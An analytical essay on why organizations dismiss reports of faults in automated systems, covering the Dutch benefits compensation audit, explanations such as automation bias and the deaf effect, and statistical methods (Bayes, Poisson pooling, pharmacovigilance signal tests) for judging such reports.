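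The government's audit service, Auditdienst Rijk, had already tested the assumption about missing letters. For *Onderzoek database met administratieve vastleggingen van verzonden brieven en ontvangen reacties* (2026), it selected 130 parents whom the government had compensated mainly because it could not show that it had properly asked for their evidence, or could not find replies they said they had sent. The audit service found a record of the first letter for all 130 parents and of a reminder for 129. The other parent had sent an incomplete reply and received a letter listing what was missing. About a third of the 130 had said they had replied to letters they received.

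This is strong evidence that the authority sent most of the letters. It is weaker evidence for the figure of 20,000, because the auditors chose only parents from the disputed category and did not judge whether any of them was a victim. A record of a letter also cannot show that the parent's reply arrived or that the authority assessed it fairly.

At first the ministry did not explicitly contradict the findings, but said nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file. In July Palmen, the responsible minister since December 2024, called the account incorrect and incomplete. She said that a missing reply was never a separate ground for compensation, and that a parent could qualify for other reasons, such as the harshness of the rules. The government had recognized about 34,000 parents as victims of bias in at least one year, but had not systematically recorded why. *NRC*'s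 figure is right only if around three in five of these parents had no other valid claim. That is possible, but the records needed to check it do not exist.

Palmen refused to reassess the parents because she thought it impractical and likely to cause great unrest. Her objection has some merit, since these families had already spent years trying to prove their innocence. But her refusal also means the government has chosen not to find out how large the error was.

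She did confirm that staff had raised concerns before 2024. Some had said the policy was too generous, others that it was implausible that so many letters had gone missing, and one had pointed to records of letters from a particular period. Each time, the compensation office kept its policy or made only limited changes. Eerenberg (2026), another junior finance minister, told parliament that the government had acted carefully and had asked for an audit as soon as it received a concrete tip. But the tip came in the summer of 2024, and the auditors say they were formally assigned in April 2025.

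Eerenberg explained that officials had wrongly assumed the records of automated mass mailings were as poor as those in CAF cases, where staff handled files manually and kept no central record of their letters. For years nobody properly checked. If *NRC* is right, the government wrongly accepted parents' claims on a very large scale, after again ignoring staff who pointed to evidence in its own files.

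The state now uses the records in new applications, objections and lawsuits. In June 2026 a court accepted them as evidence in a case brought by the children of a compensated mother, and found that they had not shown that the authority acted unlawfully. The family had received €718,250 in total. Eerenberg stressed that the court had not ruled on whether the compensation was justified, and promised that the government would never reclaim it.

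Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further damage, such as lost income or illness. The government aims to finish by the end of 2027 but expects to miss that target, and a year's delay would cost about €200 million, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

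## Why do people and organizations discount such reports?

The people who reported these faults included cancer patients, shopkeepers, hospital physicists, a compliance officer and government lawyers. Psychologists, philosophers and sociologists have proposed at least six explanations of why such warnings fail. The explanations differ on whom an organization is likely to disbelieve and at what stage, so they imply different remedies. For example, training might help staff who trust a screen too readily, but it would do little to change a company that loses money whenever it admits a fault.

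### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied it in the 1990s with flight simulations. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students tracked a moving target on a computer while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

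The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the gauges or map, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aid still raised correct responses overall, from about 84 to 89.

These students might have discounted the gauges or not looked at them. To find out, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one aircraft engine while the gauges showed the other engine was failing. This second group knew how reliable each source was and made 18 choices between the two. On average they favored neither, which suggests that the students in the simulator mostly hadn't checked the gauges.

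Automation bias is a better explanation for an operator missing a fault, or a helpline worker never asking for the logs, than for a manager rejecting a detailed report after reading it, because the manager has already seen the contrary evidence. The scenario was easier than real life, though, because managers seldom know how reliable the machine or the complainant is.

Radiologists have made similar errors with AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

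Other experiments have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts assessing tissue samples abandoned a correct judgment after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. This figure isn't comparable with the radiologists' results, because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested US Military Academy cadets and members of the public on an identification task, and found automation bias rates of 3.9% for the cadets and 9.0% for the public. Both groups were more likely to ignore correct advice than to follow wrong advice.

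Part of the variation may come from how much people care about the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while experts doing realistic work showed much weaker effects or none. In a randomized experiment with 2,784 people, cited in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were also less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

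If automation bias is the main cause of wrong dismissals, most of them should happen at first contact, where a technician or helpline worker sees the machine's output but needs effort to see anything else. They should affect anyone whose account conflicts with the screen, whatever their status. Making other evidence easier to check should also help more than reminders to be careful. In another of Skitka's experiments, neither a second crew member nor a prompt to verify each instruction made a difference. Teaching students about the bias helped, but they still followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after normal training.

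A sense of personal responsibility may also help. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But the researchers' attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so perhaps careful pilots feel more accountable to begin with.

### Prejudice about the speaker

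Fricker's chapter *Testimonial Injustice* (2007) uses an example from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. The fiancé's father replies, "Marge, there's female intuition, and then there are facts." He means well, but he gives her less credibility than she deserves because she is a woman, so he doesn't realize that Ripley killed his son.

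Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener believes a speaker less because of prejudice. She accepts that listeners have to use generalizations about people to judge quickly whom to believe, and that doing so can be entirely proper. Testimonial injustice is hard to prove in a single case, because one has to know how the listener would have treated the same words from someone else.

*Racial Bias in Customer Service* analyzed more than 57,000 complaints that customers had sent to major US airlines on Twitter, where the staff who answered could see profile photographs. African American customers were 12% less likely to get a reply than similar white customers, according to the University of Pittsburgh's business school. The researchers found no such difference for Asian or Hispanic customers. The study did not measure whether staff believed the complaints.

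*Complaining While Black* (Faber and Kalbfeld, 2019) examined a later stage, the decision on whether a complaint is justified. It found that complaints against the Chicago police between 2011 and 2014 were less likely to succeed when Black or Latino citizens made them. The complaints may have differed in ways that Faber and Kalbfeld could not measure, and Social Work Today (2019) quotes them as saying that they could not prove explicit discrimination.

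If this explanation is right, staff who can see who is making a report should treat the same report differently depending on the person. Hiding that information would help, and Pitt Business recommends that companies hide customers' photographs from the staff who answer them. But this would not help in an organization that distrusts everyone who reports a fault.

### Bad news that stops on the way up

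Some warnings never reach the person who could act because people are reluctant to deliver bad news. In 1970 the psychologists Rosen and Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, participants learned that another student should call home about good or bad news. They passed on good news more readily and more fully than bad news.

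Morrison and Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that managers who fear criticism, and who believe that they know best and that employees are self-interested, tend to centralize decisions and provide few ways to send criticism upward. Employees then conclude that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. In a follow-up study in 2003, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with their boss. The sample was small, the answers relied on memory, and the interviews could not show whether the concerns were justified.

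Software projects have a similar problem. Keil, Smith and colleagues note in *'Why didn't somebody tell me?'* that senior managers can take months or even years to become fully aware that a large project has gone wrong. *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting* lists time pressure and the wish to save face as possible influences on whether people report such trouble.

People who speak up about a problem can still fail. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2021), in *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents*, studied cockpit recordings from real accidents and concluded that speaking up to those in power is not enough. If silence is the main problem, senior managers have no report to disbelieve because it never reaches them, and protecting people from blame and giving them a direct route to the top should solve much of the problem.

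### Hearing a warning and carrying on

Researchers who study software projects call this failure the deaf effect. Keil and Robey coined the term in 2001 after auditors described organizations that had ignored their reports of serious problems. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, describes an experiment in which 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just received such a report and had to decide whether to launch the system or hold it for more testing. Students were more willing to change course if they thought the report was relevant. How relevant they thought it was depended partly on how credible the reporter was and whether reporting problems was part of the reporter's job.

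An earlier experiment, *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), found that the reporter's gender also affected how relevant the news seemed, which overlaps with Fricker's explanation. Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, found that men who received bad news saw less risk and were more likely to continue the project. Cuellar (2009), in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, added two more influences, an illusion of control and the sense that the workplace is highly political.

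These findings suggest that organizations should appoint credible people whose job is to deliver bad news. But the students who decided whether to delay an imaginary launch did not risk a bonus or a career, as a real manager might. The term "deaf effect" also describes the failure to heed warnings more than it explains it.

People can discount a concern while appearing to listen to it. In *Safety listening in high-risk situations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie analyzed 45 transcripts of cockpit conversations, including some from before crashes. Crew members who listened badly either dismissed a concern or engaged with it only in a token way. AECL's concession to the Canadian regulator resembled token engagement. The company reduced the number of times an operator could resume a treatment.

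### Routine exceptions and scattered knowledge

The sociologist Diane Vaughan proposed another explanation, which she called the normalization of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The book examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, even though the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again. The next time they saw damage, they compared it with what they had already accepted.

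She also described structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides its work and passes on information keeps people from understanding what is happening, even if nobody hides anything. Specialists knew about the seals in detail, but their reports grew shorter and more reassuring as they passed up the hierarchy. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended against launching below 53°F, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. They lacked the kind of data that NASA's rules for technical arguments required, and managers overruled them.

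If Vaughan is right, organizations will discount reports that resemble a familiar, tolerated problem, and reports that make sense only when read with others held elsewhere. The reporter's status should matter little. It would help to give someone access to all the reports and to have an outsider review the problems that insiders have learned to accept. But Vaughan studied one disaster in depth, so her work cannot show how often organizations with the same habits avoid disaster. Her theory is also flexible enough to fit almost any large organization after something has gone wrong.

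### Money and liability

A system's owner may also reject a report because accepting it would be expensive, as it would have been for the Post Office. Sometimes managers know the report is right and lie about it, but self-interest can also change what people honestly believe.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues tested this in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Pairs of students read the same file about a road accident lawsuit and tried to settle it, one as the injured person and the other as the driver being sued. When they learned their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterward. Both groups had the same incentives while they bargained, so knowing their side in advance probably changed how they read the evidence. The students had far less at stake than the Post Office did, and they had no colleagues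 or lawyers to contradict them.

If self-interest is the main reason people discount these reports, they should resist more when they have more to lose if a report is right, and they should believe experts little more than anyone else. Resistance should be strongest among people responsible for budgets, lawsuits or reputation. More information would not help much unless someone without the same interest made the decision.

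### Comparing the explanations with the four cases

The table tests one prediction from each explanation. "Undecided" means that the available record fits more than one answer.

| Prediction | Therac-25 | Horizon | Robodebt | Dutch benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: people who see the machine's output side with it | Supports: operators trusted the safety systems and a false low reading | Supports for investigators, who assumed shortfalls were real; contradicts for engineers who knew of faults | Contradicts: officials had legal advice against the rule | Undecided: a model selected claims, but people made the decisions in CAF 11 |
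| Testimonial injustice: the same report fares worse from a speaker who faces prejudice | Contradicts: physicists got the same denials as patients | Undecided: this would need a comparison between groups of managers | Contradicts for staff and lawyers; undecided for recipients | Supports for selection, which used nationality; undecided for objections |
| Silence: the warning never reaches someone who could act | Undecided: too little is known about AECL's management | Undecided: the Inquiry has not yet published its findings on who told whom | Mixed: a brief on the pilot did not go to the secretary, but Taylor emailed her directly | Undecided: some ministers said that they had not known |
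| Deaf effect: managers heed credible people whose job is to warn them | Contradicts: AECL dismissed hospital physicists | Contradicts: the Post Office ended the work of its own accountants | Contradicts: officials overrode government lawyers | Contradicts: managers did not act on Palmen's memo |
| Structural secrecy and normalization: nobody connects the reports, or the problem has become routine | Supports: AECL had no way to link reports, and malfunctions were routine | Supports for helpline staff; contradicts for those who discussed a known fault in 2010 | Mixed: tribunal rulings went unpublished, but an official deliberately withheld advice | Supports: the "80/20" approach treated harm to innocent families as normal |
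| Self-interest: resistance grows with the cost of admitting the fault | Undecided: AECL had sales and lawsuits to protect, but no record shows its motives | Supports: Ismay's paper set out what a review would put at risk | Supports: the budget already counted the savings | Supports for the years before 2019; possibly contradicts for the compensation scheme |

Self-interest best explains the three cases with the fullest records of what managers discussed. It explains the Therac-25 less well, because some hospital staff who had no reason to protect AECL also doubted that the machine could be at fault. It also doesn't easily explain the Dutch compensation scheme, where, if *NRC*'s account is right, officials chose the more expensive mistake because they feared another scandal. Self-interest therefore has to include concern for reputation, which can lead an organization to believe too much as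 well as too little.

Testimonial injustice is a weak general explanation, because experts with no obvious stigma were also disbelieved. It may still explain who came under suspicion and how harshly officials treated them. Robodebt's recipients and the Dutch parents depended on benefits, and a prejudice against such people could have affected nearly all of them, in which case comparing them with one another would not reveal it. A better test would be whether the same officials would have billed wealthy taxpayers on equally weak evidence, but the four cases do not include that comparison.

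Much of the disagreement among these explanations disappears when each stage of a report is considered separately. Automation bias fits the technician who told a burned patient that the burn wasn't possible. Scattered knowledge fits the helpline worker who had never heard of another case. Self-interest, unlike the other two, fits the people who wrote in 2010 that a known fault could affect legal cases. A fix aimed at one stage would have left the others unchanged.

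### How the explanations reinforce one another

Trusting a computer can lead an investigator to suspect the person using it. If the computer shows that £2,000 is missing and the investigator assumes that it is right, the only remaining explanations are a mistake or a theft at the branch. He can reach this conclusion without any prejudice against the subpostmaster, but prejudice will make the accusation easier to believe and give him less reason to check the computer. In that case, automation bias and testimonial injustice together produce more confidence in the accusation than either would alone.

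An organization that ignores reports also gives people good reason to stop making them. The next person to complain then seems to be the only one, which makes her easier to ignore. *Patients' identification and reporting of unsafe events at six hospitals in Japan* (2012) found that only about a third of patients who had noticed an unsafe event told the staff. Among those who saw no need to report, some had not expected a report to improve anything, and others feared that it would harm their treatment.

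Self-interest can also keep knowledge scattered. If comparing two databases would force a manager to cancel prosecutions, the manager has little reason to ask for the comparison. Helpline staff then stay unaware of similar cases, even though no one ordered a cover-up. The people who designed or tolerated this arrangement may be at fault even if every employee was honest.

### What four scandals cannot show

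The four cases are well known because the reports turned out to be true. Organizations also receive many mistaken reports and fix many real faults before outsiders hear of them, but these don't become scandals. The cases therefore can't show how often organizations wrongly dismiss reports, or which habits distinguish the organizations that do.

Self-interest shows the problem. Suppose that 95% of all organizations would lose money by admitting a fault, and that this has no effect on whether they believe reports. The chance that four organizations picked at random would all have such an interest is:

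0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

So finding a financial interest in all four cases is weak evidence that it caused the disbelief. Documents in which people discussed the cost of admitting a fault, such as Ismay's paper, are much better evidence because they connect the interest with the decision.

The same selection affects the row on the deaf effect. The experiments suggest that credible reporters succeed more often, but not always. When a credible engineer persuades a company to fix a fault, there is usually no inquiry, so the credible people who appear in a set of scandals will mostly be those who failed.

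The other difficulty is that knowing the outcome can change how people judge an earlier decision. In 1995 Kamin and Rachlinski asked one group of people whether a city should pay for precautions against a flood. They told another group that the city had not taken the precautions and a flood had happened, and asked whether the city had been negligent. About three quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but a majority of the second group thought the city had been negligent.

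An inquiry similarly knows which memo mattered, while the official who received it had to pick it out from many others. The anti-corruption commission made a similar point in Morrison's defense. Hindsight is less of a problem where people recognized the danger at the time. For example, people could see that the department's own 2014 test of averaging needed an explanation without knowing how Robodebt would end.

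Testimony about motives can also be unreliable. In *Safety listening in organizations*, Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025) found 36 terms and definitions for how people respond to safety concerns, most of which referred to the listener's motives. They suspect this is because the research relies on surveys and interviews, which record how people perceive listening instead of what listeners do. Inquiries also depend heavily on interviews, and their witnesses may face prosecution or want compensation. Even honest witnesses can misremember, as did the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study, who often "remembered" seeing signs that had never appeared.

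### What hospital complaints add

Research on hospital complaints avoids some of these problems, because the researchers did not choose complaints that had proved true. Reader and Gillespie (2020), in *Stakeholders in safety*, asked 137 English hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, for the first 25 typed complaints they received after each of two dates in 2013, and used 2,017 complaints from 59 trusts. Two trained coders graded the severity of every clinical error or act of neglect that patients and families described. The coders did not know whether the accounts were accurate.

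They then compared the complaints with each trust's mortality ratio, the number of patients who died divided by the number expected to die given how ill they were. Trusts with more severe complaints tended to have more excess deaths. The correlation was 0.27, where zero means no relationship and one means a perfect match. Mortality was not associated with the number of complaints per admission or with how negative the language was.

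Severity also added to what hospitals learned from their own staff. After adjustment for trust size, staff surveys and incident reports explained about 3% of the differences in mortality, which was not statistically significant. Adding patients' surveys and complaints raised this to about 18%. The number of incidents staff reported was not associated with mortality either. Reader and Gillespie suggest that this number may reflect how willing staff are to report. That fits the research on silence, and these hospitals were not selected because of a scandal.

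The link is modest, and because the study tested several measures on only 59 trusts, chance may have exaggerated it. Critics also dispute how well the mortality ratio measures safety. A correlation between trusts shows that complaints as a group contain information about harm, but any particular complaint may still be wrong.

Other research also suggests that feedback from patients and families is informative about safety. Gillespie and Reader (2022), in *Online patient feedback as a safety valve*, used software to find safety incidents in comments that patients and families had posted online. The results were associated with hospital mortality and independent of the incidents that staff had reported. Mathias (2017), in *Patient complaints identify surgeons with higher rates of postop complications*, reports that a study of 32,125 surgical patients in the United States found complication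 rates 13.9% higher for surgeons with the most complaints than for those with the fewest. Those complaints were informative about safety even though they were about rude and disrespectful behavior.

But hospitals miss much of what patients notice. In the Japanese study, the hospitals' reporting systems contained only 17.1% of the unsafe events that inpatients described to the researchers.

Reader and Gillespie's *The active patient* identified 4,159 attempts by patients and families to prevent harm, described in 1,857 English complaints. Staff cooperated with 50.6% of the attempts and ignored or resisted 30.4%, while the letters did not describe the response to the rest. One woman raised the possibility of a blood clot when her husband entered the hospital and again during his treatment, but staff insisted that he had an infection, and he died of the clot. These figures come only from people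 unhappy enough to complain and give only their side, so staff probably cooperate more often than this with patients in general.

Patients who fixed a problem themselves, by correcting a medication or cleaning a dirty room, succeeded more often than those who asked staff to act. Their problems tended to be simpler, but they also needed less cooperation. People who report a fault in an automated system can rarely fix it themselves. A daughter who sees that her father's drip is empty can find a nurse or another hospital, but a subpostmaster could neither see the error in Horizon nor correct it.

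## When is it reasonable to doubt a report?

Patients' complaints contain real information about harm, but a help desk that assumed every caller was right could still be wrong most of the time. Early users of a new system run into its common faults, and the owner fixes them. After a few years the remaining faults are rare, but people still misread screens and mistype figures about as often as before. The share of fault reports that are correct therefore tends to fall as a system matures, and most reports about a mature system may be honest mistakes.

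*Understanding Customer Problem Troubleshooting from Storage System Logs* (2009), by Jiang, Hu and colleagues, covers 636,108 customer cases from 100,000 commercial data-storage systems. A significant share of the cases arose because customers didn't know enough about the system. An error message alone was a poor guide to a problem's cause, so even an engineer who believed the customer might not know where to look.

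An engineer who spends a week investigating a mistaken report has a week less for real faults that others have reported. Accepting a mistaken report can do far more harm. The organization may withdraw a useful product, frighten people without cause, or compensate people it has not harmed, as the Dutch government may have done on a large scale. It may also repair the wrong part and leave the real danger in place.

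### How much one report proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a report should change someone's mind:

odds of a fault after the report = odds before it × (chance of such a report if there is a fault ÷ chance of such a report if there is none)

Suppose that 1 in 100 complaints about an accounting program reflects a system fault, so the odds are 1 to 99. A customer reports that a total changes whenever she closes a file and reopens it. If this complaint is five times as likely with a fault as without one, the odds rise to 5 to 99, or a probability of about 4.8%, so her complaint still probably doesn't reflect a system fault.

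If a second customer independently reports the same thing, the odds increase fivefold again:

| Matching independent reports | Odds of a fault | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |

The figure of five depends on how specific the symptom is. "My accounts are wrong" fits a user's mistake about as well as a software fault, so it barely changes the odds that the software is at fault. When someone can name the keys they pressed, as the operator in Tyler could, the report is much harder to explain as a coincidence.

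The reports also have to be independent, meaning that if there is no fault, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Two people who misread the same confusing button will describe the same symptom even though the program works as designed.

An owner can also get the base rate wrong. It usually estimates the rate from the reports it has confirmed, so wrongly dismissing correct reports lowers the estimate. If 10 of every 100 reports are right but investigators confirm only 2, the owner will put the base rate at 2% and see less reason to investigate the next report. An average over several years is also a poor starting point for judging reports about a program that changed last week.

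Even a correct base rate justifies doubting a report only for some purposes. If a case has a 4.8% chance of involving a fault, a support manager with hundreds of cases might reasonably put it near the bottom of the queue. But a prosecutor couldn't reasonably treat the 95.2% chance that there was no fault as evidence of theft, because most of the people in cases without a fault might have made an honest mistake.

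### How pooling reveals a pattern

Suppose a company receives an average of four complaints a week about one problem, and then 12 arrive in a single week. If complaints arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k complaints) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

Here λ, the weekly average, is 4. The chance of 12 or more complaints in a week is about 0.1%, so ordinary variation would produce that many about once in 21 years.

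Now suppose the complaints are split evenly among six regional offices that keep separate records. Each office expects 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.67 complaints and receives 2. The chance of receiving 2 or more in an ordinary week is about 14%, so an office will see this seven or eight times a year. None of the six has reason to think anything unusual has happened. In the same way, Post Office helpline staff could sincerely tell each caller that no one else was having problems.

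Telling each office to be more alert wouldn't help much, because if every office raised an alarm at two complaints, at least one would do so in about 61% of ordinary weeks. Somebody has to add together the complaint counts from all six offices.

Pooled counts also produce false alarms. A company that tracks 200 kinds of complaint, each averaging four a week, should expect one of them to reach 12 or more in a week by chance about every five or six weeks. The alarm is a good reason to read the 12 complaints, but it doesn't mean they are right.

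### Why a count can mislead

The 0.1% figure assumes that only chance or a new fault could have raised the number of complaints. If the company tripled its customers that week, 12 complaints would be normal. An agency that sends letters in monthly batches will get complaints in clumps. If one person posts a template online and ten others submit it, the 11 complaints may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

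Publicity is harder to allow for because it can prompt both mistaken reports and accurate ones that people had not bothered to make. It also favors certain problems. Dai and colleagues point out that the AI failures people report on social media are those that make popular posts, while a flaw that affects a small group may never spread. One partial remedy is to count incidents by when they happened rather than when they were reported. If a television program prompts reports of crashes from the previous five years, this method spreads them across those years instead of showing a sudden increase.

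The share of cases that people report also varies. In the Valencia region of Spain, researchers used health records to find cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, that followed COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors and others had reported only about 27.5% of them. *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* also cites earlier research in which the share ranged from 12% to 64%, depending on the vaccine. At those extremes, two equally safe vaccines could differ fivefold in the number of reports.

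### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators have dealt with these problems for decades. The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) accepts reports from patients, relatives, clinicians and manufacturers without first judging whether a vaccine caused the illness, as *Myocarditis and Pericarditis following COVID-19 Vaccination* explains. Many reports are unclear. *Post-licensure safety surveillance of 9-valent human papillomavirus vaccine* examined 42 reports of possible Guillain–Barré syndrome and found that 28 lacked enough information or did not fit the standard definition.

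Regulators often don't know how many people have taken a drug, so they can't calculate how often it causes harm. Disproportionality analysis avoids the need for that number by comparing reports with other reports. One common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = (share of this drug's reports that mention the symptom) ÷ (share of all other drugs' reports that mention it)

Suppose 10 of a drug's 200 reports mention liver damage, compared with 100 of the 10,000 reports about other drugs. The shares are 5% and 1%, so the ratio is 5. A common rule, used for example in *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, treats a ratio of at least 2 as a signal if there are three or more reports and a statistical test shows that chance is an unlikely explanation. A software company could use the same method to compare complaints about one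 version of a program with complaints about other versions.

If a drug gains users, reports of every symptom should rise together, so the ratio of liver damage reports to other reports should stay the same. But publicity about liver damage would still raise that ratio. The method also needs a comparison group that the fault does not affect. If every branch uses the same faulty software, comparing branches may not reveal the fault.

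Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024), in *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, warn that neither a high ratio nor a low one shows whether a drug caused the harm. They cite an estimate that over 66% of published analyses claimed more than their data supported. One consequence was unjustified alarm among clinicians about pancreatitis in people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Weak signals can also make real ones harder to notice.

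A signal is a reason to look at better data. In 2005, VAERS received more reports of Guillain–Barré syndrome after a newly licensed meningitis vaccine, but an analysis of health records found no link, according to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025). Stopping the vaccinations would have left people unprotected for no benefit. The same monitoring program found that a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox did increase the risk of seizures, and doctors went back to giving two separate injections. Gandhi and colleagues work for Pfizer, a vaccine maker, but they acknowledge that this kind of monitoring can miss real harms as well as raise false alarms.

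Health records can mislead too. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested a common method that compares the rate of an illness after vaccination with its usual rate in the same database. The test included conditions that the vaccines were not thought to cause, and the method wrongly flagged between 20% and 100% of them, depending on its settings. Corrections reduced these false alarms but made the method miss more real effects.

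### Testing while reports arrive

Checking the data every week also raises the risk of a false alarm, because each check is another chance for a coincidence to look like a signal. Sequential tests use a threshold that limits the total risk across all checks, however many there are.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents such a test for finding groups that a system harms more than others. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. For example, if men aged 18 to 29 make up 10% of the people vaccinated, an administrator might test whether they account for more than 20% of the reports.

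One version of the test works like a series of bets that the group's share is above 20%. With simplified figures:

1. The administrator starts with an imaginary stake of $1.
2. A report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and a report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.9.
3. If the stake reaches $290, the administrator flags the group.

If the group's true share is exactly 20%, the bet is fair, because the stake is multiplied on average by 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $290 is at most 1 in 290. An administrator who watches 29 groups therefore has at most a 29 in 290, or 10%, chance of ever raising a false alarm. If the group files half the reports, the stake will typically reach $290 after about 50 reports in total. The real test also adjusts the size of the bet as reports come in.

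The researchers replayed VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. With 29 groups and a threshold of twice the expected share, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on March 23, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on May 8, after 241 reports. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which illness to look for. In 2021, individual case reports from Israel and the United States pointed to myocarditis, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making*.

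To run the test, the administrator has to know each group's share of the users. The basic version also treats reports as independent draws from a stable population, though the researchers explain how to relax this. The hardest assumption concerns who reports. If a group files 1.75 times its expected share, and its members report at most 1.25 times as readily as average for the same amount of harm, then:

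true relative risk ≥ 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

The reports show that the group suffers harm at least 40% more often than average. But if its members might be 1.75 times as likely as average to report the harm they suffer, the reports no longer show that the group suffers more harm than average.

Dai and colleagues also tested how much reporting behavior matters, using data on about 183,000 mortgage applicants refused by three large US lenders. They simulated complaints and looked for groups in which financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. The betting test generally found such groups even when healthier applicants were the least likely to complain. A faster but less rigorous version sometimes did badly. With one setting, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5% above normal.

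The test detects unequal harm, so it can miss a fault that affects everybody equally. But the groups don't have to be demographic. They could be people who received different batches of a medicine, or users of different versions of a program. Comparing versions would make it easier to find a fault that came with an update.

### When many sincere drivers were wrong

In the mid-1980s, many owners of the Audi 5000 reported that their cars had suddenly accelerated from a standstill or low speed and that the brakes had failed. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calculated 556 such complaints per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28 for all vehicles. Publicity, including a 1986 broadcast of *60 Minutes* titled "Out of Control", inflated the Audi figure, but a twentyfold difference needed an explanation.

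Government engineers examined the car and found no combination of failures that would open the throttle and disable the brakes at the same time without leaving physical evidence. They concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. A driver who makes this mistake feels the car speed up while she believes she is braking, so many drivers could sincerely report the same thing even if their brakes worked.

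User error did not explain why Audi drivers pressed the wrong pedal so much more often than other drivers. According to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*, the engineers noted that the pedals and seats were arranged differently from those in comparable American cars and that many of the drivers had not owned their Audi for long. A faulty idle-speed regulator also made the engine surge, which may have startled people into pressing the wrong pedal. Although the drivers were probably wrong about the brakes, they had correctly noticed that something about the car was unusual.

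Pollard and Sussman (1989), in *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, extended the investigation to ten makes of vehicle and reached a similar conclusion. Manufacturers increasingly fitted a lock that made drivers press the brake before shifting out of park, and reports of sudden acceleration in driveways and parking lots fell substantially. The drop is good evidence that drivers had been pressing the wrong pedal, and it shows that a designer can often prevent a user's error. If NHTSA had accepted that the brakes were failing, manufacturers might have replaced sound brakes while drivers went on making the same mistake.

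Belt (2025), in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*, argues that the finding is wrong. *How Brakes Can Fail During a Sudden Acceleration Incident* (2024) proposes that the brakes could lose effectiveness during an incident and work normally afterward, and criticizes NHTSA for repeatedly citing the 1989 conclusion to deny later petitions. Relying on that conclusion created a real risk because NHTSA used the typical features of pedal error to sort complaints about later cars, so a new fault that produced the same features might have received little attention.

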